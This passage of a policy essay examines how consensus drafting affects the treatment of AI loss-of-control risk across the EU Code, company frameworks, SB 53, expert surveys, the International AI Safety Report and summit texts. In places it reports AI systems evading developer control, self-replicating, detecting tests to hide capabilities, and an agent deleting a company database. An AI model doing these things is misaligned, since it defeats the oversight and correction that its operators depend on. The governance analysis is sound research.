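The second draft had a separate commitment on whistleblower protection, but the final Code does not. The chairs of the safety chapter evidently still thought the subject important. In a statement published with the final text, they described inadequate whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel. They refer to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, while Torchio and Goodger see concessions to industry, and both may be right. Dropping the commitment was a real setback for people who fear loss of control, because an employee may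 be the first person to notice that a company is ignoring a dangerous model.

Authors can therefore make concessions without a consensus rule if they need the cooperation of the people they regulate. But the definition of loss of control became more detailed over the same eight months. The chairs made concessions on disclosure and reporting, which would have imposed costs and scrutiny on companies whether or not anyone expected a catastrophe.

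### Company frameworks and international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a memo by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. The memo is not fully independent of the other evidence here, because its first author, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair of the EU Code and co-wrote the interview study of standards committees.

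The two kinds of document differ most clearly in how they identify risks. The standards describe a procedure for identifying risks and leave each organisation to apply it. The frameworks usually start from a short list of catastrophes, such as CBRN attacks and cyber offence, and set capability thresholds that trigger tests or safeguards. Meta's thresholds, for example, determine whether it stops development, withholds the model or releases it.

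The frameworks do worse on other points. They rarely explain why a threshold is where it is, or what reaching it implies about the probability and severity of harm. Most thresholds are qualitative, whereas aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The frameworks also tend not to discuss the limits of what is known about the risks they cover, though the standards tell organisations to do so. A company writing alone can therefore name a disaster that a general standard omits without indicating how likely it is.

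Ziosi and colleagues barely discuss loss of control, and they do not blame the consensus rule for the gaps in the standards. They point out that standards bodies designed the standards before general-purpose AI and update them slowly. They consider the long process of refinement through consensus a strength because it produced a mature vocabulary and structure.

OpenAI did not have to satisfy a committee when it wrote its April 2025 framework, but it still put some loss-of-control risks in a weaker category. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irremediable. It set thresholds for AI self-improvement, and said it would halt development at the highest level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it placed autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards among its "research categories",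 which had no such thresholds. The requirement that a risk be measurable works much like NIST's demand for evidence.

Companies have also weakened their own frameworks. In the same April 2025 edition, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic had committed to pause training if it lacked the safeguards that a model's capabilities called for. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with weaker ones, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. Neither company needed an outsider's consent, but competition still gave both a reason to lower their standards.

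Single authors can also strengthen a text quickly. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. This wording closely resembles the definition the EU chairs had published two months earlier.

### A California law and a Chinese framework

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, needed only a majority in each house of the legislature and the governor's signature. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The routes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, including the risk that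 a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law does not specify when a developer must stop.

A stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, had failed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The voting rule was the same for both bills, but after one person's veto blocked the first, the next version contained fewer duties while still covering models that escape control.

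State cybersecurity bodies wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles and advises developers to make sure people can intervene. The first version, published a year earlier, warned that a future AI might replicate itself and try to seize control from humans, a more dramatic warning than any in the public ISO texts. But the framework is guidance, so officials could include the warning without requiring any company to pay for a test.

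| Text | Who held the pen | Who could block it | What it asks for on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | Appointed chairs | The Commission; companies could refuse to sign | Assessment, treatment, and a halt if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | The company | Its own leadership | A halt at the highest level of self-improvement; research on some other routes |
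| SB 53 (2025) | State legislators | A majority in either house, or the governor | Assessment and treatment under the developer's own framework |
| China's Framework 2.0 (2025) | State cybersecurity bodies | Their supervising authority | Non-binding advice on treatment |

### Which comparisons isolate the agreement rule?

On average, these texts treat loss of control more seriously than the ISO and IEEE documents. Consensus rules could explain the difference if they lead drafters to understate the risk, but three other explanations could also account for it.

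The first is purpose. Companies wrote their frameworks to deal with catastrophes, so it is not surprising that the frameworks include loss of control. EU lawmakers had also assigned loss of control to the rules for the most advanced models before the chairs began work. The general management standards had no such assignment.

The texts also differ in who wrote them. Yoshua Bengio, who takes loss of control seriously and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the Code's working group on technical safeguards. The sceptical contributors to IEEE's P3395 project could also publish without anyone's consent. If they had written the Code under the same procedure, its list might have looked more like the one Hugging Face wanted.

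ISO/IEC 23894 dates from early 2023, before most of the evidence about deceptive and disobedient models appeared. Differences between it and a code from mid-2025 could therefore reflect two more years of research as well as the effect of the consensus rule.

The two texts closest in date and subject are SC 42's October 2024 draft on generative AI and the November 2024 first draft of the EU Code. Both covered loss of control, but the SC 42 draft only named it, while the Code's chairs made it one of six mandatory risks. The consensus rule can hardly have caused much of that difference, since the national bodies had not yet commented on the SC 42 draft. At most, its drafters had anticipated their objections. The case against consensus will be stronger if the clause on autonomy shrinks or disappears in SC 42's published version, since the Code's equivalent grew.

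INCITS's frontier AI standard will allow another useful comparison once it is published. The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and several of its members already have their own frameworks. If those companies individually commit to halting development under certain conditions, then help write a joint standard with no halting requirement, the omission will be hard to attribute to ignorance or lack of interest. It could still reflect the wishes of other participants, or a reluctance to turn a revisable promise into a standard.

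The closest thing to a controlled test may come from Europe. Oliver and colleagues described the Code as a possible bridge until harmonised European standards for general-purpose models are ready. Such a standard would serve the same law and apply to the same companies, but a committee would have to agree on it. The test would be imperfect because the committee's members would differ from the nine people who led the Code's safety groups. But the committee would start with a published text that already makes covering loss of control mandatory, and any decision to remove it would have to appear in a draft or comment that researchers could ask to see. The European Commission's final chapter also limits the damage from such a decision, because signatories can rely on international standards only "to the extent they cover the provisions of this Chapter".

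## Do international AI assessments and summit texts say less than experts believe?

Committees that write AI standards leave almost no public record of what their members privately believe. International assessments and summit texts are easier to compare with expert opinion, because researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists how likely a catastrophe is, or what worries them most. The answers vary widely with the question and the choice of respondents, so whether the texts say less than experts believe depends heavily on which survey results are used for the comparison.

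### What 272 specialists estimated

The most detailed estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the study, which the research group MIT FutureTech ran with the University of Queensland from September to November 2025. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

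The study covered 24 risks, but each expert estimated severity only for those within their expertise. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years, so 15 points for "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

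Under business as usual, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). The category closest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Mitigations lowered its mean estimate by 8 points to 9%, so the business-as-usual estimate was about 17%.

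The study's one-in-six chance of catastrophe by 2030 sounds far worse than anything in the official texts, but the study set a fairly low bar for catastrophe. More than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state would each qualify. MIT FutureTech told participants to rate an outcome by the highest level that any type of harm reached. A software agent that caused more than $100 billion in losses without hurting anyone would therefore count as a catastrophe, just as human extinction would.

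The category is also wider than loss of control. One participant included a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while carrying out a user's task. Some loss-of-control risks, such as an AI system copying itself, could instead belong under dangerous capabilities. Adding the categories together would not solve this. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the risks overlap and can set one another off, and that the researchers warned against combining them.

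The answer format may also have raised the figures. People tend to spread probability over the categories they are shown, so an expert who had no idea might divide the points evenly among the five levels, which would give catastrophe 20%. Even with mitigations, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups of people. The experts did distinguish between risks, so the format doesn't fully explain their answers, but the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

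The mean also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. It would be 17% if every expert said 17%, or if a fifth said 60% and the rest said about 6%. Saeri and colleagues found the most disagreement about severity at the catastrophic end, and found that misalignment was among the harder risks to judge because there is no historical record of it. Some participants thought misalignment was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". Others thought that AI with current designs had no goals of its own. Participants still disagreed widely after three rounds of feedback, as in the earlier forecasting tournament.

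### Who was on the panel

The researchers recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey. Up to 109 other respondents came through the form or targeted outreach.

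People who choose to work on AI risk, and then volunteer for a study of it, are probably more worried than other AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although the threshold was around 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose match, since 17% would count as compatible with 1.7%.

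Only nine participants worked for a frontier AI company, so the panel may have missed confidential evidence of higher or lower risk. It is still a useful benchmark for an international assessment, because assessment writers come from much the same community.

### What AI researchers in general think

AI researchers as a whole are a broader comparison group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The data are old, from 2023, but this is the most recent large survey here with both a mean and a median. Of those surveyed, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*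 (2026).

The gap between these two figures shows how divided the researchers were. The less worried half gave 5% or less, which adds at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. A drafter who reported "about 5%" would describe the typical respondent accurately but leave out most of the concern in the group.

The survey team invited about 20,000 people, of whom only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined because many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question gave similar results,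 with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the wording of one version, but it does not show whether the people who declined were less worried than those who took part.

A larger survey, of 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, did not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) categorised the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. In answer to another question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

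O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate gives existential risk too much prominence. They also think that asking researchers to predict a catastrophe treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. But their own question doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and of serious job losses at 80% might well name job losses and add nothing to the count for existential risk, so the findings of the two surveys can both be correct.

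| Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panellists with relevant expertise, 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals by 2030, without new safeguards | Mean about 17% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
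| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question as in 2023 | Mean 50.5% before the event |

The similarity between 17% and 16.2% is a coincidence, since the questions concern different harms over different periods. The Harvard figure is an extreme example of how a self-selected sample can skew results.

A text that reflected all this evidence would treat loss of control as a possible catastrophe, say that specialists' estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of ten or more, and give some figures. It would not suggest that most AI researchers consider loss of control their main concern.

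### Who has the last word on the International AI Safety Report?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the UK, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. But the countries involved do not approve the text.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under Bengio as Chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then went to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of the panel. The panel gave technical feedback only, and the writers used it where they thought it appropriate. The writing team had full discretion over the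 content, and the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

That is not consensus drafting, because a government can press for a change but cannot hold up publication until it gets one. Any understatement of risk in the report therefore can't be blamed on an agreement rule, and a frank treatment of risk doesn't show that such a rule would have allowed the same text. Informal pressure is still possible. The UK government provides part of the secretariat, and writers who want ministers to use the report have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the countries advising on it.

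The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned publicly about loss of control, and Dietterich, who criticized the 2023 survey. Arvind Narayanan, another adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", a view that O'Donovan and colleagues draw on. Hugging Face, which had compared loss of control to science fiction when the EU was drafting its Code, was one of the industry reviewers. This range suggests that the chair, Bengio, did not want only like-minded contributors, although he takes the risk seriously and had the final say.

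The advisory panel for the 2024 interim edition included an official from the US Department of Commerce (Bengio 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The 2026 list of 29 countries includes China but not the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based.

Some of the writers probably also gave estimates in the Delphi study. Two of the three chapter leads, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, and four members of the writing group are among the study's co-authors, many of whom served as panellists. This is the closest public evidence of what the drafters of an AI assessment believe. It can't directly test whether the assessment says less than they believe, because the published answers are anonymous and these six people are a small part of the writing team.

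### What three editions report about loss of control

All three editions have a section on loss of control.

| Edition | How the writers describe it | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Hypothetical scenarios on which researchers disagree | About 3 of 27 pages on risks |
| January 2025 | AI outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | A separate section |
| February 2026 | AI outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | 8 of 51 pages on risks |

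In the 2026 edition, the section on loss of control is the longest of the eight on individual risks. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation get about seven pages each, and effects on jobs get five. Page counts are a crude measure, since writers may need more space for a confusing subject than for a dangerous one, but they show that the edition does more than mention loss of control in passing.

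The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also covers the worst outcomes, acknowledging that part of the field takes even human extinction seriously as a possibility. It reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high ...".

That is a fair account of the disagreement, but it gives no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "some" means three professors or half the field, or whether "modest" means 1% or 20%. The 2023 survey had been public for a year, and its median and mean would have fitted into the same sentence. Without them, a sceptical minister can conclude that a few people believe something implausible, and a worried one can conclude that experts expect to lose control.

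The writers may have had good reasons to leave out numbers. They knew that people such as Dietterich thought the survey was loaded, and people tend to repeat a figure without its caveats, as the IPCC learned from its sea-level table. But their 2026 edition draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts, so they don't oppose forecasts in principle.

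The change of definition affects which future incidents count as loss of control. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto outside computers, and nobody knows how to stop it for a week, until an engineer finds a cheap fix. This case could meet the 2025 definition because there was no clear path to regaining control during that week, but it would not meet the 2026 one, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) welcomes the narrower definition because it reserves the term for events that could be catastrophic and need a different kind of emergency response. But a government that counts only such events may see none until it is too late to learn from them. The July 2026 hacking incident, which staff quickly contained, would meet neither definition.

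The 2025 edition noted "modest advancement" since May 2024 towards the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control. The next year's edition judged that current systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The Delphi estimate of 17% does not contradict this, because it covers the years to 2030 and much milder events. But the later edition also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". If so, failing to find a capability in tests is weaker evidence of its absence than it used to be.

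Such a finding can also go out of date quickly, because developers may replace the models a yearly report describes before most people read it. The 2026 edition was finished about five months before the July incident and nine months before METR's November warning about automated research. METR still rated the current risk as low, so the 2026 judgement may well have been right.

### Dissent and scope

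The 2024 edition has a page headed "Differing views" after the Chair's closing note. The UK government described the report's approach as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no separate section for dissent. The writers still describe disagreements among researchers in the body of the text, but this does not give advisers a way to sign an objection. Readers of that edition cannot easily tell whether an adviser from, say, Kenya or China thought the section on loss of control was too alarming or too mild.

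The writers also made the 2026 edition narrower than the previous one, which had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. After consultation, they limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, which kept loss of control in and left several better-documented harms out. The EU Code's chairs had made a similar choice. In the 2024 survey of researchers, bias and privacy each concerned about as many respondents as alignment and control did, so anyone who compared only the 2026 edition with that survey might mistake the edition's narrower scope for an exaggeration of severe risks.

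Bengio and colleagues wanted the narrower report to complement a new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and asked it for annual reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel does not cover military uses of AI. This division of labour is sensible, but it could make loss of control look like a specialist concern. A government that read only the UN panel's reports for an overview would depend on the panel to cover loss of control, which the Safety Report already covers in detail.

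### Agreement on research in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus includes research on loss of control, which counts against the view that the need for agreement keeps that subject out of a text. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to identify priorities for AI safety research on which they broadly agreed. Both American and Chinese scientists contributed to the document that followed in May, which divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment.

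Selection explains part of this. The organisers invited people to a meeting on AI safety in Singapore, and few people who consider the subject a distraction would attend. Bengio was one of the leading contributors, and the group built on the Safety Report that he chairs. In the 2024 survey, only about 7% of respondents named existential risk or alignment and control as their greatest worry.

The question was also easy to agree on. A researcher who puts the chance of losing control at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20% can both support research on how to detect it, and the first may expect the results to be reassuring. Research priorities don't require companies to run tests or governments to endorse a probability. They also bring funding to the people who write them, which gave participants a reason to favour a long list. The Singapore text is therefore good evidence that a group can name loss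 of control by consensus, but much weaker evidence that the same group could have agreed on how likely it is or when a developer should stop.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Summit declarations are closer to true consensus drafting than the Safety Report is, because each government decides whether to sign. They are also much shorter and more political.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Treatment of severe risks |
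|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from problems of control |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks from AI that can evade human oversight or replicate without permission |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or the UK | General support for safe and trustworthy AI |
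| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI, with voluntary measures |

At first sight, the number of signatories explains the pattern well. A group of fewer than 30 governments agreed on a warning, while the texts with 60 or 80 signatories contained nothing comparable. Each additional government could object, and many of those that joined later had more pressing concerns, such as access to computing power.

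The description of loss of control became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul even though the number of signatories barely changed, which complicates this explanation. However, China signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul. Its absence may have made it easier to agree on details, or officials may have learned more about the subject in the six months between the summits.

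Politics changed at least as much as the numbers did. The British hosts had called the first meeting an AI Safety Summit. France called its meeting an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and both put more weight on investment, inclusion and public benefit. The US also changed administrations between Seoul and Paris, and the new vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The UK government declined to sign partly because it thought the statement did not deal adequately with national security, so at least one of the missing signatories seems to have wanted more about serious dangers. If the hosts never proposed a warning about catastrophe, its absence was not the result of an objection.

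Lack of evidence is a poor explanation for the milder summit declarations. Bengio's team published the 2025 edition of the Safety Report days before the Paris summit and the 2026 edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, where the UK government planned to showcase it. Many of the governments had nominated advisers to the report, so they had access to its section on loss of control, which mentioned human extinction. They then endorsed declarations with no comparable warning. Those declarations understate the risk as experts see it. It is harder to say whether they understate what the governments believed, because nobody has surveyed ministers.

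### The calls for human control in November 2026

References to human control reappeared in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

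The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement. Either the two sides had agreed to less than Bessent thought, or they were willing to say something aloud that they would not put in writing. If the second explanation is right, the written text contained less than the two sides had agreed in the talks, even though only they had to consent to it.

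The US and China had both endorsed the milder New Delhi declaration nine months earlier. The smaller group may have made stronger language possible, since two governments need not satisfy 80 others. But events since New Delhi, including the July incident, had also given leaders more reason to talk about control in a group of any size. Any government can also support "human control" as a goal without estimating how likely that control is to fail.

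On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office reports in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he warned AI may be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The UK plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

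The G20 brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It normally adopts declarations by consensus, so China, Russia and the US would all have to accept the text. The group is smaller than the one at Bletchley but more varied in some ways. If the final compact describes how people could lose control of AI and requires countries to report incidents, the need for many governments to agree will look like a smaller obstacle than the politics of the Paris and New Delhi summits suggested. If it only affirms that humans should remain in charge, readers can compare it with the British proposals, which would show what the hosts had wanted before the bargaining began.

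## Which drafting methods keep a minority's severe risk in the text, and what do they cost?

Drafters who cannot agree on how likely a disaster is may still agree on how divided their field is, or on what to do when nobody knows the probability. Several fields have based drafting procedures on this. The most elaborate comes from nuclear safety, where engineers have to plan for earthquakes that no one has recorded at a plant's site.

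### Agreeing on how divided the field is

In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). The commission and two other sponsors then funded a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure, which it published in 1997. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarise the committee's work in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* and conclude that disagreements between such studies commonly came more from how they had used their experts than from the seismology.

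The committee distinguished four things that people may mean by expert consensus:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert believes in the same probability distribution.
3. All the experts agree that a combined distribution represents them as a group.
4. All the experts agree that a combined distribution represents the whole informed scientific community.

SSHAC studies aim for the fourth kind of agreement, on how views are distributed across the field. This is much easier to reach than agreement on the science, because a sceptic can accept that a tenth of the field holds an alarming view without sharing it.

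In the full version of the procedure, outside researchers present and defend their own models before a panel. The panel members act as evaluators, who must weigh all the models rather than promote their own. They show that they understand an argument by explaining it back to the person who made it. Each member then gives a personal probability distribution and, separately, an estimate of the distribution across the whole field. A team of integrators, usually two or three people, combines these estimates and takes responsibility for the result. Independent reviewers follow the project from the start and check that the team considered every relevant model and gave reasons for any it left out.

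Suppose the ten experts from the earlier example used this procedure. Two put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, two at 1% and six at 0.1%. SSHAC integrators would ask whether the two experts at 10% can support their figure with evidence or reasoning that the others find credible, and how common each view is in the wider field. The table shows how the answers would change the mean. In the last two rows, the other views keep their original proportions.

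| What the panel concludes about the 10% view | Pooled chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| It is as common in the field as on the panel | 2.26% | 226,000 |
| One specialist in 100 holds it | 0.42% | 42,000 |
| Nobody can defend it, so the integrators drop it | 0.33% | 33,000 |

The report would include the whole distribution as well as the mean, so readers would see the 10% view in the first two cases. Even with a weight of 1 in 100, that view accounts for about a quarter of the expected deaths.

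The middle row follows a suggestion by Budnitz and colleagues. In an earlier study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give such an expert a fifth of the total weight. The integrators could instead ask the panel how many of a hundred specialists would agree with that expert, and assign a weight of 1 in 100 if the panel said only one.

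The 2018 guidelines are stricter. Under them, the technical team should remove views it considers indefensible rather than keep them at a low weight for the sake of inclusiveness. This keeps out fringe claims, but it gives the team a great deal of power over a subject as disputed as loss of control. NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views. It also warns that people overestimate the likelihood of an event that makes a good story, but tend to draw their ranges too narrowly, especially if they consider only published models. The IPCC had worked under a similar restriction when it left out rapid ice loss in 2007.

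### Two expensive earthquakes that never happened

The first study to use SSHAC's most demanding level assessed earthquake shaking at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned site of an underground store for nuclear waste. It took three years and several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts, according to *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013). Because the store had to last 10,000 years, analysts later extended the results to shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million. At that probability, the study gave a peak acceleration 11 times that of gravity.

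Most qualified seismologists regarded shaking at the upper end of these results as physically impossible. The study had put no upper limit on its statistical distributions of shaking, so the estimates kept rising as the probabilities fell. The US Department of Energy then launched a five-year research programme, at $1 million a year, to find out how strongly the ground could shake. Researchers tested the strength of the rock and studied precariously balanced boulders that strong shaking would have toppled. AI has no comparable physical record to rule out the most extreme scenarios, so an inflated estimate of AI risk might be much harder to correct.

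Switzerland's experience was longer and more contentious. In 1999, the nuclear regulator told plant operators to run a study at the most demanding SSHAC level. Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, counts 13 workshops and 17 meetings to gather the experts' judgements. Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, reported that the preliminary results had failed every check in his review, and objected that the method could greatly overestimate the hazard in seismically quiet regions because it let uncertainties accumulate without limit. Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that these checks were simply separate calculations with different and often questionable assumptions.

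The operators paid for a second study to reduce the uncertainty. More data did not always help, because different ways of measuring the soil at the plants led to significantly different models, but the experts eventually narrowed the overall uncertainty about how each site would respond to an earthquake. The regulator accepted most of the new study but found that it had not examined the sources of earthquakes in enough depth. It replaced that part with a model from the Swiss Seismological Service, and the combination gave mostly higher hazard estimates than either study had alone, according to ENSI's *Updated seismic hazard assumptions require new safety cases*. In May 2016, almost 17 years after its original request, the regulator ordered the operators to use the higher values, according to ENSI's *PEGASOS* page.

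This doesn't settle whether Klügel was right about the first study, because the regulator, ENSI, compared its new values with the second. But the procedure kept severe possibilities in view. ENSI was mainly positive about the first study and used it to improve earthquake safety at the plants, though it noted the "substantial spread" of the results.

The procedure has also become routine. Every nuclear power plant in the United States now has a study at the second-highest level. The lowest level needs only about two people on the technical team and two reviewers, so a committee on AI could try a small version. However, a review panel of the US National Academies thought SSHAC's statistical methods were at times more sophisticated than the data justified. That criticism would apply more strongly to loss of control of AI, where there are fewer data than for earthquakes.

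### Testing the experts first

Structured expert judgement gives more weight to people who have shown that they know the limits of their knowledge. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) drew on two-day workshops held in 2018 with 22 specialists in the United States and the UK. The specialists first gave ranges for quantities in their field that the organisers could check. If a specialist gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. Capturing only ten shows overconfidence, while capturing all 20 with enormous ranges tells the organisers very little, so the researchers weighted each specialist by both accuracy and informativeness.

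The specialists then estimated how snowfall, meltwater and ice flow would change each of the three great ice sheets if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C. They also judged whether extremes would coincide. For example, the same hot decades could drive both ice flow and meltwater in Greenland, so if ice flow exceeded a level it had only a 5% chance of exceeding, the chance of equally extreme meltwater could be higher than 5%. Including such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

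With 5°C of warming, the pooled judgements gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea level of 51 cm by 2100, and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the scenarios, the top of their "likely" range was 94 cm, compared with 35 cm in the IPCC's 2013 report. None of the 22 specialists had to accept the pooled figures as their own view, so nobody needed to remove the upper tail to get a colleague to sign.

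The method protects the views of well-calibrated experts, who may not be the worried ones. An alarmed specialist who did badly on the test questions could have almost no influence. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* adds that it is hard to calibrate judgements about poorly understood events that nobody has observed. This problem is acute for AI, since accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament did not correlate with views of long-term risk.

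### A second range for what nobody can rule out

The IPCC used the ice-sheet elicitation in its 2021 report without making it the main forecast. It based its likely range for sea-level rise on processes it understood fairly well. For less understood processes, it used the elicitation and a model of collapsing ice cliffs to describe a separate, more severe path. It explained what would have to happen for sea level to follow that path, and included the path in the Summary for Policymakers, labeled as low confidence.

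The report calls such cases low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, but its definition also covers outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Authors who thought a collapse improbable could therefore accept the same sentence as authors who thought its probability unknowable, and so could the governments that approved the summary. In the ten-expert example, the drafters could publish the range of 0.1% to 1%, then separately describe how a more dangerous system might escape control and explain why two of them think such an escape is much more likely.

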